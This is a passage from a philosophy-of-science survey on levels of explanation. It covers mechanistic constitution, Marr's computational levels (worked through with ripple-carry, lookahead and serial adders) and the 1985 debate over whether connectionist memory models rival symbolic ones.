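The tests miss some working parts. A bicycle's bottom bracket is the fixed housing in which the axle between the pedals turns. The bicycle won't work without it, but stimulating the bracket can't make the bicycle go, because the bracket only stays in place. Similarly, removing one kidney may have no visible effect on the concentration of the blood, even though both kidneys were regulating it, because the other usually makes up for the loss. Craver and colleagues therefore present their criterion as sufficient but not necessary.

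This creates a difficulty with background conditions. If a mouse's heart stops, the mouse can't learn a water maze, and when the mouse starts swimming, its heart beats faster. The heart therefore seems to satisfy both halves of the original test, though few people would call it a working part of spatial memory. The stimulation experiment rules out the heart, since making it beat faster does not teach a mouse where the platform is. But the bottom bracket also fails this experiment, and it is supposed to be a working part. The experiments alone don't explain why the bracket is part of its mechanism but the heart is not part of the mechanism for spatial memory.

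Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that the new criterion keeps the spirit of the old one while avoiding its confusions. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* objects that the criterion reduces constitution to causal mediation, the relation in which one event affects another by way of a third. This objection has some merit, because all three experiments look for ordinary causal relations between a touch, a neuron and a movement. But the retreat still has parts, because the neuron's firing is one of its stages, and a stage of a process is part of that process. The critics are right that the experiments reveal the causal path, and that one has to add the claim that the path as a whole is the phenomenon.

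### Top-down causation

Scientists often say that activity at one level causes activity at another. For example, when someone starts a game of tennis, their muscle cells begin to use more glucose. The whole person plays the game, and this seems to cause a change in their cells.

*Top-down causation without top-down causes* (Craver and Bechtel 2007) analyses such cases as a combination of causation and constitution. When Hal starts to play, nerve signals make his muscles contract. The muscles convert ATP, a molecule that supplies energy, into ADP, and the extra ADP allows the reactions that break down glucose to go faster. The signals and contractions are part of Hal's playing tennis, and they cause the change in glucose use in the ordinary way, so we don't need to suppose that the game exerts any further influence on the cells. Craver and Bechtel call the result a *mechanistically mediated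 effect*.

They reject causation between levels of mechanism mainly because a cause should be distinct from its effect, a reason that also applies to realization. The philosopher David Lewis observed that saying a whole sentence does not cause one to say its first half. Similarly, LTP begins with the opening of NMDA receptors but does not cause it, because the opening is part of LTP. "LTP" can also refer to the resulting stronger synapse, which the opening of the receptors does cause. This ambiguity probably explains why talk of bottom-up causation often sounds natural.

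Small things can still affect large ones. If a virus kills a general, this is ordinary causation, because the virus is not one of her working parts. Her heart is a working part, so her death from a heart attack has both a causal and a constitutive component. When her heart stops, it causes her other organs to fail by cutting off their oxygen. The failure of those organs constitutes her death rather than causing it as a further event. Kistler, in *Mechanisms and Downward Causation* (2009), accepts this division but argues that the account needs changes to handle apparent downward causation.

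### Is the word "level" necessary?

Craver and Bechtel say that the causal relations in these examples are all *intralevel*, meaning that they hold between things on the same level. But "same level" has no useful meaning for levels of mechanism, as Darden's example showed. The virus and the general aren't even parts of one mechanism. Craver and Bechtel's argument requires only that neither the cause nor the effect is a part of the other.

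This supports the philosopher Markus Eronen, who argues that we can do without levels and talk instead about composition and scale, meaning how large something is or how fast it happens. These two concepts can describe the mouse, its hippocampus, the synapses and the receptors without suggesting that the world comes in layers. We lose very little by adopting Eronen's proposal, provided that "composition" means composition out of *working* parts. A speck of dirt on the mouse's fur is also small and attached to the mouse, but it does not help to explain how the mouse finds the platform. "Level of mechanism" is a convenient name for this stricter relation, and it does no harm as long as nobody infers that two things share a level because they are about the same size.

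Laura Franklin-Hall's objection is harder to answer. She argues that the mechanistic account does not specify how to divide a system into parts. Suppose a researcher draws a line around CA1 and a random piece of adjacent tissue. Destroying this block would presumably impair a mouse's navigation as much as destroying CA1 would, and recordings from the block would change as the mouse learned. The experiments can show that something in the block matters, but not that the block is a sensible unit.

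Craver's partial answer is that biologists divide systems at causal interfaces, into parts that work more or less independently of one another. A good division would then put cells that interact strongly into the same part and separate those that interact weakly. This counts against the random block, but it gives less guidance about a system in which almost everything interacts strongly with everything else.

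Craver also accepts that there can be several correct ways to divide a system into parts, depending on what one wants to explain. This is harmless when the divisions explain different things, as Golgi's and Hodgkin's did. It is more of a problem when two people divide the same system differently to explain the same behaviour. They can try to settle the disagreement by making narrower interventions. Tsien and his colleagues, for example, removed one kind of receptor from one kind of cell, which gives much better evidence about which parts matter than destroying the whole hippocampus would. But researchers can only use narrower interventions to choose between divisions that someone has already thought of.

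## How do Marr's levels relate to levels of mechanism?

Craver counts Marr's levels as levels of realization, not levels of mechanism, because all three describe the whole system. In a cash register, a single wheel can be at a lower level of mechanism than the adding because it is a physical part of the register. The algorithm is neither a spatial part of the computation nor an early stage of it.

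Craver adds that an algorithm realizes a computation only in the right context. Suppose a device subtracts 1 from 3 and gets 2. If the numbers stand for themselves, it has found a difference. But they might be logarithms to base 10, in which case 3 stands for 1,000, 1 stands for 10 and 2 stands for 100. The device has then divided 1,000 by 10, because

$$\log\frac{a}{b} = \log a - \log b$$

The device can be identical inside and do the same subtraction in both cases. The subtraction counts as division because of how people or other machines supply the device's inputs and use its outputs. So when Marr's levels describe a whole system, they describe how it operates in its surroundings.

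### An adder and its parts

A single device can have both kinds of level. One example is a *four-bit ripple-carry adder*, a circuit that adds two four-digit binary numbers. From left to right, the columns are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 0101 is 5, 0011 is 3, and their sum, 1000, is 8.

The circuit contains four smaller circuits called *full adders*, one for each column. A full adder receives a digit from each number and a carry from the column to its right. It produces one digit of the sum and a carry for the column to its left. In 0101 + 0011, every column except the last produces a carry:

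| Column | Digits | Carry in | Sum digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2s | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4s | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8s | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A full adder can consist of five logic gates. If it receives the digits *a* and *b* and the carry *c*, it produces

$$s = (a \oplus b) \oplus c \qquad\qquad c_{out} = ab + (a \oplus b)\,c$$

Here ⊕ is "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 if its two inputs differ. Letters side by side mean "and", and + means "or". In the 2s column, the digits 0 and 1 differ, so the first XOR gate gives 1. The second XOR gate takes this 1 and the carry, also 1, and gives a sum digit of 0. One AND gate gives 0, because the digits are not both 1. The other AND gate gives 1, because the digits differ and there is a carry. The OR gate produces a carry of 1.

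The gates contain transistors, which are tiny switches that a voltage turns on or off. A common design for an AND gate uses six of them. Four produce the opposite of the correct output, and the other two reverse it.

The adder, its full adders, their gates and the transistors form levels of mechanism. Each is a working part of the one before it, and no part can add 5 and 3 by itself. But we can ask Marr's three questions about the adder as a whole, and then again about one full adder.

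| | What does it compute, and why? | By what procedure? | What carries out the procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit adder | The sum of two numbers, because the machine around it needs totals | Add the columns from right to left, passing on any carry | Four full adders in a chain |
| Full adder | How many of its three inputs are 1, because a column can have two digits and a carry | Combine the two digits, then combine the result with the carry | Two XOR gates, two AND gates and an OR gate |
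| AND gate | Whether both its inputs are 1, because two 1s in a column produce a carry | Find the opposite answer, then reverse it | Six transistors |
| Transistor | Arguably nothing; it lets current through or blocks it | None | Silicon with traces of other elements |

All the answers in a row describe the same thing, while each row describes a part of the thing in the row above. The last column connects each row to the next by listing the parts of the thing described. The four full adders and their wiring together realize the procedure for adding, but each full adder is only a part of the adder. The "why" answers connect a row to the one above it. For example, a full adder needs a third input because of its place in the larger circuit.

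A *carry-lookahead adder* computes the same function by a different procedure. For each column, its gates first find whether the column will generate a carry by itself (*g*), which happens if both digits are 1, and whether it would pass on a carry from the right (*p*), which happens if exactly one digit is 1. If we number the columns from 0 on the right, the carry into the 8s column is

$$c_3 = g_2 + p_2\,g_1 + p_2\,p_1\,g_0 + p_2\,p_1\,p_0\,c_0$$

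In the example, the 1s column generates a carry and the next two columns would pass it on, so $g_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are all 1. The third term is therefore 1, and so is the carry. The circuit computes this carry from the digits without first finding the carry into the 4s column.

The lookahead adder is faster than the ripple-carry adder. If every gate takes one unit of time, the leftmost digit of the sum can take eight units to settle in the ripple-carry adder but only four in the lookahead adder. Both circuits compute the same function with the same kinds of gate, but the designer has changed the algorithm by connecting the gates differently.

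### Marr's questions at more than one level

In *Marr's Three Levels*, McClamrock (1991) argues that Marr's scheme conflates two ways of changing an explanation. One is to break a system into smaller components. The other is to switch from describing something by its role in a larger system to describing only its local properties.

These changes can occur separately. McClamrock's example is a processor that stores the contents of one register at a certain address in memory. This action might record the carry from an addition at one point in a program and add a letter to a line of text at another. Redescribing it from storing a number to recording a carry puts it in context but doesn't divide it into smaller steps.

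The same is true of the two AND gates in a full adder. They are physically alike and compute the same function, but one detects that both digits are 1 and the other detects that a carry has arrived in a column that will pass it on. We can tell which is which only from the wiring around them.

McClamrock proposes that a system may have any number of algorithmic levels, including none, and that we can ask Marr's three kinds of question at each of them. A computer can run a program that imitates another computer, which runs a program of its own, so an algorithm's basic steps may be further algorithms rather than physical events. McClamrock thinks Marr's scheme would be a strong and probably false empirical claim if it meant that a cognitive system has exactly three levels of organization.

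The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini reaches a similar view in *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*. A processor contains an arithmetic unit and memory registers, which contain logic circuits, which contain gates. Piccinini thinks one can ask at each of these levels what the thing computes, by what algorithm, and how the algorithm is implemented. He is more cautious about brains, which also have many levels. One can ask what a brain region or a neuron does and how it does it, but it doesn't follow that everything in a brain computes.

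This caution seems right, and it applies to computers as well. We can explain how a transistor blocks a current, but the explanation is about electrons in silicon and doesn't involve an algorithm. The NMDA receptor may be similar. It needs two conditions to open, so it behaves rather like an AND gate, and we can ask what this behavior is good for. But the receptor doesn't seem to produce it by carrying out an algorithm. Marr's questions therefore recur at several levels of mechanism, but at low enough levels the question about algorithms has no answer.

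The higher levels also help us find the lower ones. McClamrock points out that someone who thought a heart was for making noise would study the resonance of its chambers. The ripple-carry adder has 20 gates, and someone who didn't know what it was for might sort them by type into eight XOR, eight AND and four OR gates. Sorting them by column is much more useful, but the reason to do so is that the circuit adds. This partly answers Franklin-Hall's complaint that mechanists have no rule for dividing a system into parts. A good hypothesis about what the whole computes can suggest where to divide it, though the hypothesis might be wrong.

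### One hierarchy or two?

Even if Marr's questions recur within a mechanism, computations don't fit easily into the hierarchy of parts. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir, in *Integrating computation into the mechanistic hierarchy in the cognitive and neural sciences*, explain that this is because implementation and composition are relations of different forms. A circuit implements an abstract adder if there is a suitable mapping from its physical states to the adder's states. For example, we might map every voltage near zero to the digit 0 and every voltage near that of the power supply to the digit 1. The mapping is suitable if, whenever the voltages change, the corresponding digits change as the abstract adder requires. A full adder is related to the four-bit adder by being one of its parts, not by such a mapping.

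There are two main ways to deal with this. On a *single hierarchy* view, computational and physical properties belong to the same hierarchy of mechanisms. A full adder's counting of 1s is then one of the activities that make up the addition. On a *separate hierarchy* view, addition breaks down into column sums and then into logical operations, while the circuit breaks down into smaller circuits and then into transistors. Implementation connects the two hierarchies. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir object that a single hierarchy makes computational explanations look less important than they are, and has trouble with multiple realizability. *No computation without implementation?* replies that these objections fail, but raises a possible deeper problem for the single hierarchy.

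A third kind of adder, the *serial adder*, has only one full adder and a memory that holds a single digit. It adds the 1s column, stores the carry, then uses the same full adder for the 2s column, and so on. It follows the same right-to-left procedure as the ripple-carry adder, but with one full adder instead of four.

The serial adder seems to favour separate hierarchies because it computes four column sums with only one full adder. But Craver's levels of mechanism relate activities, and the full adder acts four times, each time performing part of the whole addition. A single hierarchy can therefore accommodate the serial adder if its items are activities and not just pieces of hardware. We would still need a further relation to connect "adds 1 and 1" with a description of the voltages that realize it. The choice between the two views probably matters less than it seems, since on either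 view an explanation of the adder has to use both this relation and the part-whole relation.

Harbecke (2020), in *The methodological role of mechanistic-computational models in cognitive science*, proposes combining Marr's and Craver's standards for a good explanation. A satisfactory explanation of a cognitive system would cover several levels of mechanism, give a computational analysis of at least several of them, and map the parts of each computation onto particular entities and activities in the brain. Such an explanation would fill in most of a table like the one for the adder.

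Harbecke thinks that neither standard is enough alone. If we know that the visual system computes edges, and roughly which brain regions do it, we still can't explain what the cells in those regions do, or predict how a drug or a genetic defect will affect sight. Conversely, a map of every signal from the eye to the cortex wouldn't explain what information the signals carry or why the brain processes it in this way.

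He also argues that a mechanism alone does not fix which function a system computes. He takes the main argument from Shagrir, who describes a circuit whose gates compute different logical functions depending on which voltages we label 0 and 1. The ripple-carry adder shows the same thing. If we decide that a high voltage means 0 and a low voltage means 1, every AND gate becomes an OR gate. The whole circuit still adds, but the fixed carry into its first column now counts as 1. The voltages that used to mean 5 + 3 = 8 now mean 10 + 12 + 1 = 23, which is also correct. (The answer includes the carry out of the last column, which is worth 16.)

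Both readings fit the circuit's internal workings. But if the circuit is in a till and its output controls the display, only one reading will give the customer the right bill. Piccinini uses this kind of point against the conclusion that computation lies outside the mechanism. He argues that we can identify the relevant function by looking at which of the circuit's effects matter in its context, and a wider mechanism could include the display. Harbecke replies that a change in a system's remote environment can alter what it computes without altering its physical inputs and outputs. The adder example doesn't settle this dispute, because the display is close by and causally connected to the adder. But it does show that we can't always tell what a part computes by examining that part alone.

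Harbecke's contrast between brains and hearts is less convincing. He says that a description of a heart's pumping mechanism and its place in the body may explain the heart completely, whereas a brain also needs a computational explanation. But his claim about hearts depends largely on including the heart's place in the body. McClamrock's example of the heart as a noisemaker suggests that we need to know what a heart is for, as we do with a brain, although in the heart's case the answer doesn't involve information. Harbecke also leaves open how many levels an explanation must cover, though he finds it implausible that we need computational descriptions all the way down to molecules or atoms.

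### Are algorithms sketches of mechanisms?

A *functional analysis* explains a capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities. "Add the columns from right to left and pass on any carry" is a functional analysis of adding. In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011), Piccinini and Craver argue that functional analyses are sketches of mechanisms that leave out some structural details. Filling in those details turns the sketch into a full mechanistic explanation. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini concludes that psychological explanation is neither distinct from neuroscience nor autonomous, because both describe aspects of the same mechanisms.

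A good reason to want some connection with mechanisms is that an explanation can predict correctly but misdescribe how a system works. The right-to-left procedure, for example, predicts the lookahead adder's correct answer to every sum, but the circuit doesn't work that way. The philosopher David Kaplan and Craver have a rule that excludes such cases. A model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between the mechanism's components. In the right-to-left procedure, the carry into the 8s column depends on the carry into the 4s column, but in the lookahead adder the first does not depend causally on the second. As Zednik points out in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, the rule allows an explanation to be incomplete, but what it includes must be correct.

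Egan argues that this rule excludes too much. On her account, a physical system adds if we can map its states to numbers so that, whenever it goes into the states for *n* and *m*, those states cause it to go into the state for *n* + *m*. This doesn't require each number to correspond to the state of a separate component. In Seung's model of the neural integrator, an eye position corresponds to a state of the entire network rather than of any component. If the rule requires components, it implies that a well-supported model of this kind doesn't explain anything. If the rule also accepts states of the whole network, Egan thinks it requires only that something in the brain realizes the function, which she never denied.

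Egan also thinks a mathematical function can explain something that a list of physical events leaves out. If someone reaches for a cup and misses, we might say their motor system miscalculated the distance. We could describe the physical changes in their neurons, but to call the result a miscalculation, we have to compare it with the function the system normally computes. A mechanist can reply that a heart can also malfunction. Egan accepts this, but distinguishes malfunctioning from getting an answer wrong.

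Her argument is convincing as a defence of the computational level, but it is less clear that it helps with algorithms. An algorithm has intermediate steps, so an algorithmic explanation includes claims about what happens between the input and the output. The mapping for *n* + *m* specifies only the input and the output, and all three adders satisfy it.

Other critics of the sketch thesis point to models that contain deliberate falsehoods. In John Hummel and Irving Biederman's model of object recognition, for example, certain connections carry signals at infinite speed. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf argues that nobody intends to replace these connections with more realistic ones, because they help researchers understand what synchronized firing contributes to recognition. But Zednik expects researchers to replace them once they want to predict details such as reaction times. The equations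 for a full adder support his point. They treat the gates as instantaneous, which is harmless if we just want the answer to a sum, but we can't use them to explain why the ripple-carry adder is slow until we add a delay for each gate.

Bechtel and Shagrir defend the algorithmic level differently. They argue that each of Marr's levels makes a unique contribution, and that the algorithmic level identifies *design principles*, or patterns of organization that have the same result in many different materials. For example, modellers have found that a circuit in which X and Y inhibit each other can act as a switch under a wide range of conditions. The switch needs a strong input to turn on, and the input then has to fall well below that level before it turns off. This pattern is common in the networks that regulate genes, but one can work out what it does without knowing which molecules X and Y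 are.

Zednik objects that a pattern of organization has no effects beyond those of the physical things that have it, and asks why an explanation should mention the pattern at all. But an explanation can be useful because it picks out which physical facts matter. If we rebuilt the ripple-carry adder with electromagnetic relays, it would be much slower, but sums with long chains of carries would still take longest. If we kept the transistors and rewired them as a lookahead adder, most of the difference in delay between sums would disappear. The organization therefore explains the pattern of delays, even though it has no causal power of its own.

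Zednik proposes instead that an algorithmic explanation describes a mechanism's operations, and an implementational one describes where in the mechanism they happen. This fits the two adders well, since the ripple-carry adder performs the four column sums in four places and the serial adder performs the same sums in one. But it doesn't seem to cover everything we want from an implementational explanation, because we can know where a column sum happens without knowing how the gates perform it.

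In *The Limits of Mechanistic Explanation in Neurocognitive Sciences*, Rusanen and Lappi dispute Piccinini's earlier proposal that computational explanation is a kind of mechanistic explanation. They accept that mechanists can explain a whole by its parts, but argue that a computational theory can also explain the parts by the task of the whole. For example, a synapse might change because the change stores a value that the brain needs for a calculation. In the same way, wires connect the full adders because the digits in a column can add up to more than 1. This is a real kind of explanation, but mechanists can accept it. Zednik notes that both Craver and Bechtel recommend studying the larger system in which a mechanism has a role.

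Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, defends part of the sketch thesis. She agrees with Piccinini and Craver that leaving out structural details is not enough to make functional analysis a separate kind of explanation. But functional analysis also describes the structure of a task, and she argues that it is distinct if that structure doesn't depend on mechanisms. The adder makes this independence somewhat plausible. A binary sum divides into columns because of the way we write numbers, and it would do so even if nobody had ever built a machine to add them. But the order in which a particular device processes the columns depends on the device.

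### Is an algorithmic explanation complete without the parts?

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Egan says we can't fully explain cognition without understanding neural mechanisms. Bechtel and Shagrir think all three of Marr's levels are necessary, and Piccinini and Craver want to integrate functional analyses into neuroscience, not discard them. The two sides disagree about whether an algorithmic explanation that leaves out the parts that realize the algorithm is complete, or is an unfinished explanation of something else.

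Egan's example of a forest fire suggests that an explanation can leave out details and still be complete, depending on what we want to know. "Someone started it deliberately" explains the fire without mentioning the wind or the chemistry of burning wood.

Suppose a ripple-carry adder is in a sealed box, and we notice that it takes longer to add 0101 and 0011 than 0101 and 0010. The algorithm explains the difference. The first sum produces carries in three columns, each of which affects the next, and the second produces none. Adding that the gates contain transistors would not improve this explanation, but it would help to explain other facts, such as why the delay is a few billionths of a second rather than a tenth.

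A mechanist might answer that the explanation already assumes some parts, because something in the box has to realize each carry. This is true, and if nothing did, the explanation would be false. But an explanation can depend on there being some realization without describing it. In this sense the algorithmic explanation is complete, at least as an answer to the question about the delays.

Autonomy also requires that we can test the explanation without facts about what realizes it. We can do some of this testing from outside the box by timing more sums. But someone could build a lookahead adder with delays that imitate the timing of a ripple-carry adder. The two boxes would then give the same answers at the same speed, and we would have to open them to find out which algorithm each uses.

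One way to do this is to force the carry into the 4s column to be 0 and add 0101 and 0011 again. In the ripple-carry adder, the 4s column now gives a sum digit of 1 and no carry, so the 8s column gives 0. The result is 0100, or 4. In the lookahead adder, the 4s column also gives 1, but the carry into the 8s column doesn't depend on the carry we changed. It is still 1, so the result is 1100, or 12.

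## Is a connectionist model a rival to a symbolic model or a lower-level account of it?

In 1985 psychologists argued about whether a network model of memory described a different procedure from the models it challenged, as when two adders get the same answers in different ways, or the same procedure in more detail.

### One set of connections for many memories

In the late 1960s Michael Posner and Steven Keele showed people distorted versions of a pattern. In some conditions, people later classified the undistorted prototype more accurately than the versions they had seen. This suggests that memory stores something like an average. But in other experiments, the details of single experiences also affected how people performed. Some psychologists proposed that memory keeps every experience separately, which seems to require unlimited storage.

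McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, proposed that each experience changes the same set of connections. Their network consists of units with activities between −1 and +1, and every unit has a connection to every other. When a pattern arrives, unit *i* receives an external input, $e_i$, and an internal input from the other units. The learning procedure, known as the delta rule, compares the two:

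$$\delta_i = e_i - \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\,a_j \qquad\qquad \text{change in } w_{ij} = S\,\delta_i\,a_j$$

As in the past-tense network, $a_j$ is an activity and $w_{ij}$ is a weight. *S* is a small constant. Suppose the external input is 1, all the weights are zero, *S* is 0.1, and seven other units each have an activity of 0.5 or −0.5. The error, $\delta_i$, is 1, so each weight moves up or down by 0.05. If the same activities occur again, each of the seven units contributes 0.025 to the internal input, for a total of 0.175, and the error falls to 0.825. With enough repetition, the other units can supply most of the input, and part of the pattern can restore the rest.

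In one simulation, a boy knows two dogs called Rover and Fido and sees other dogs in the park, which his father just calls "dog". Eight units represent the name and sixteen represent the dog's appearance. Each park dog's appearance is a random distortion of a typical dog's. After 50 rounds of learning, the same weights restored Rover's appearance from the name "Rover" and the typical dog's appearance from "dog", although the two appearances differed in only one of the sixteen units.

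McClelland and Rumelhart also wanted to explain word recognition without *logogens*. In John Morton's logogen model, each word has its own detector, whose threshold drops whenever it fires, so people recognize a word more easily the second time. The model is not a full classical architecture, because logogens have no internal structure, but it has a discrete item for each word. The model has trouble explaining why the benefit shrinks if the word changes from speech to print, or from a man's voice to a woman's. One could add more detectors, but it is hard to know where to stop. McClelland and Rumelhart's network had no detectors for whole patterns, yet it responded to a familiar pattern most strongly if it had just received that pattern, less strongly if it had just received a similar one, and least strongly if it had received neither.

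McClelland and Rumelhart then simulated experiments by Bruce Whittlesea, who had people copy strings of letters and later identify briefly flashed strings. In one experiment, accuracy per letter rose by 0.27 for the strings people had copied and by 0.16 for new strings equally close to the prototype. The simulated gains, on a different scale, were 0.24 and 0.15. They report that the simulation matched the direction of every difference within an experiment.

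This is good evidence that one set of weights can produce both effects. It is weaker evidence that human memory works this way, because what the network can learn depends heavily on how the modeller encodes the stimuli. If each feature has its own unit, the network can't learn some categories that people can. It can learn them if its units represent combinations of features, but McClelland and Rumelhart admit they have no principled way to choose the combinations.

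### Is distribution only a matter of physiology?

In *A question of levels* (1985), Broadbent objected that distributed storage is only a matter of physiology. According to Rumelhart and McClelland, he assigned psychology to Marr's computational level and distributed storage to the implementational level.

Rumelhart and McClelland answer that Broadbent left out the algorithmic level, where psychologists state most of their theories. The logogen model belongs there because it describes how people recognize words, not just which words they recognize. Evidence about reaction times, or about how performance declines in noise, also mainly concerns the procedures people use.

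McClelland and Rumelhart seem to be right that their own model also belongs at the algorithmic level. The delta rule specifies how weights change but not which cells or molecules change them. They ran the model on a computer, whose circuits are very different from a brain's, and it was still the same model. They don't criticize the logogen model for being physiologically implausible, since its defenders could say that the brain spreads each logogen over many neurons. A logogen spread over a thousand neurons would still be one logogen with one threshold. The distributed model differs in its procedure, which has no separate item for each word.

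Broadbent also argued that systems with localized storage can compute anything that distributed systems can. Rumelhart and McClelland reply that psychologists need a stricter kind of equivalence, and give the example of sorting. One way to sort a list is to find the smallest item, then the smallest of the rest, and so on. For 1,000 items, this takes 499,500 comparisons. Another is to merge single items into sorted pairs, pairs into sorted fours, and so on, which takes fewer than 10,000. The two procedures compute the same function, but someone who timed them could easily tell them apart.

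Memory models can differ in the same way. Imagine a simplified network without error correction, in which each experience changes the weight between two units by the product of their activities, and units also connect to themselves. If the experiences are the vectors $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and the cue is $c$, the internal input is

$$\Big(\sum_k x_k x_k^{\mathsf T}\Big)\,c \;=\; \sum_k x_k\,(x_k \cdot c)$$

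The network adds experiences together when it stores them, while a system with separate records adds them together at retrieval, giving more weight to those that resemble the cue. The results are identical, but a network with 24 units needs only 576 weights, however many experiences it has had, whereas separate records of 1,000 experiences take up 24,000 numbers.

McClelland and Rumelhart accept that models that store each experience separately make the same predictions as their own model in most of their simulations, but they expect error correction to produce differences. For example, people learn more from repetition if they have had time to forget. If the other units already supply 0.8 of an input of 1, the error is 0.2. If forgetting has reduced the 0.8 to 0.4, the error is 0.6, and the next repetition changes the weights three times as much. A model that just stores another copy needs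 some other explanation for this effect.

So Broadbent's argument fails as stated, but the reply doesn't establish that the distributed model is a rival to the logogen model. Showing that both are at Marr's algorithmic level isn't enough, because one algorithmic model can implement another, as when a program imitates a different computer.

### Compiled programs

Rumelhart and McClelland recognize this problem. They say many of their colleagues compare the logogen model to a program in Pascal, a high-level programming language, and the distributed model to assembly code, which lists a processor's individual instructions. A compiler translates Pascal into assembly code. For example, it might turn the statement "total := price + tax" into instructions to load the price, add the tax, and store the result.

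The three instructions together realize the assignment, because carrying them out in that order is the same thing as assigning the total. The loading step is only a part of the assignment. The analogy therefore involves both realization and composition, but the assembly program as a whole realizes the Pascal program. This realization is exact, so unless the machine or the compiler is faulty, the Pascal program correctly describes what the assembly code does with prices and taxes.

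If logogens were related to networks in this way, psychologists could mostly ignore the networks. Chater and Oaksford (1990) point out that we can understand a program in PROLOG, another high-level language, independently of the software and hardware beneath it.

Rumelhart and McClelland reply that Pascal and assembly code correspond exactly only when a compiler has produced the assembly code from the Pascal. Compiled Pascal programs make up a small fraction of possible assembly programs. A programmer writing assembly code directly might jump into the middle of a calculation and use whatever number is left in a register. A Pascal program could imitate this, but its variables would stand for registers and memory addresses, not prices and taxes. Nobody compiled the brain from a theory of logogens, so we shouldn't assume that such a theory describes it exactly.

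This is a good reason not to assume an exact match, but it doesn't rule one out. Learning or evolution might produce a match without a compiler. A child who learns to add on paper, for example, may come to follow the carrying procedure quite exactly. Whether people recognize words by anything like logogens is a further empirical question.

### Newton's laws

Rumelhart and McClelland prefer to compare the two kinds of model to Newtonian mechanics and quantum theory, a comparison they credit to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. The two theories make practically the same predictions about a thrown ball. Quantum theory associates a wavelength with every moving object, and the ball's is about $10^{-34}$ metres, far too small to notice. The wavelength of an electron in a hydrogen atom is comparable to the size of the atom, so Newton's laws fail there.

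The ball is composed of particles, but Newton's laws and quantum theory are related by approximation, not composition. Approximation alone does not put one thing at a lower level than another. For example, 3.14 and 22/7 approximate each other, and neither is at a lower level. Quantum theory counts as lower-level here because it describes the ball in finer detail, not because Newton's laws are slightly wrong.

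Rumelhart and McClelland think that logogens and prototypes are approximations of this kind. A logogen theorist has to decide whether a word has one, two or three logogens. In the distributed model, the traces of a spoken and a printed word can overlap to any degree, so the network can have the equivalent of half a logogen. If Rumelhart and McClelland are right, nothing in the network is exactly a logogen, but something in it behaves much like one in many experiments, and psychologists can reasonably keep using the term to describe those results.

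On this view, a network model can be both a lower-level account and a rival. Similarly, Newtonian and quantum mechanics disagree about the electron, and only one of them is right. McClelland and Rumelhart say their model is partly at a different level and partly a different description of cognition. They also allow that it might be an exact variant of some other model.

Physicists understand when Newton's laws will fail, so the physics analogy implies more than a loose resemblance. The simulations of Whittlesea's experiments similarly show when prototypes are a good approximation. The network responds as if it had stored a prototype after learning many examples, or examples close to the prototype. When the examples are few and far from the prototype, it responds most strongly to the examples themselves. This seems to be the best support for the analogy, since it identifies the conditions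 in which a simpler theory works. Rumelhart and McClelland don't give such specific conditions for most of the other concepts they call approximations.

### Smolensky's subconceptual level

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) developed the analogy into a general account of what networks describe. At the *conceptual level*, the elements of a theory stand for things people consciously think about, such as the words *go* and *went*. At the *subconceptual level*, the elements are the activities of individual units, which stand for much finer features. In the past-tense network, for example, a unit might respond to a rounded sound that comes after a front sound and before a back one. A concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

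Smolensky puts the subconceptual level between the conceptual and neural levels. The units in a connectionist model resemble neurons in some ways, but they have no location in space, whereas distance affects how neurons connect. Units also typically send continuous values, while distant areas of the cortex communicate by discrete signals. Modellers choose what the units represent mainly by analysing the task, because so little is known about how neurons represent something like grammar.

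His central hypothesis concerns intuition, in which he includes perception, fluent speech and most skilled performance. He thinks that a complete, formal and precise account of these processes is generally feasible only at the subconceptual level, and that any account in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or only approximately true.

He illustrates this with Pylyshyn's suggestion that we could find a network's representation of coffee by subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. Some of the remaining features, such as a burnt smell, would be the same for coffee in any container, but others, such as brown liquid touching porcelain, would not. Starting with a can of coffee would give a different result. There are many overlapping coffee patterns, and a theory with a single symbol for coffee treats them as identical.

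Smolensky's subconceptual level doesn't exactly fit either of the two main schemes. The activity of one unit is part of the coffee pattern, which resembles the part-whole relation between levels of mechanism. But his equations for how all the activities change describe the whole network, as Marr's levels do. A theory of concepts and a theory of units both specify representations and a procedure, so both are algorithmic in Marr's sense. The subconceptual level is therefore best understood as a finer-grained description within the algorithmic level. Rumelhart and McClelland had already suggested that the algorithmic level might contain many sublevels.

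Realization and approximation can also occur together, because realization is a relation between states and approximation is a relation between laws. The motion of molecules realizes the soup's temperature, but it makes heat flow from hot to cold only overwhelmingly probable, not certain. Similarly, a pattern of activity could realize someone's thought of coffee even if no exact law about concepts predicted their next thought. A critic of symbolic models can therefore accept that networks realize concepts but deny that networks implement a symbolic program.

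The symbolic approximation is better for some processes than for others. Smolensky supposes that when a novice consciously follows a rule, the network retrieves a pattern that encodes the rule, keeps it stable and acts on it, one rule at a time. A symbolic program describes this process quite accurately. With practice, the connections come to produce the answer directly, before the network can retrieve the rule, and the symbolic description becomes much less accurate. A symbolic model might therefore describe someone better while they are learning to solve physics problems than after they become an expert.

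Smolensky says his hypothesis is false if successful networks merely implement symbolic programs that account exactly and completely for behaviour. Showing that a network *could* run such a program would not refute it, since networks and conventional computers can simulate each other. A conventional program that simulates a network has symbols for activities and weights, not for coffee or cups, just as the Pascal imitation of assembly code had variables for registers. The dispute is about whether a complete theory can be stated in terms of concepts. Smolensky aims to formulate his hypothesis rather than argue for it, and he expected a proper test to take at least a decade.

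### A difference at every level

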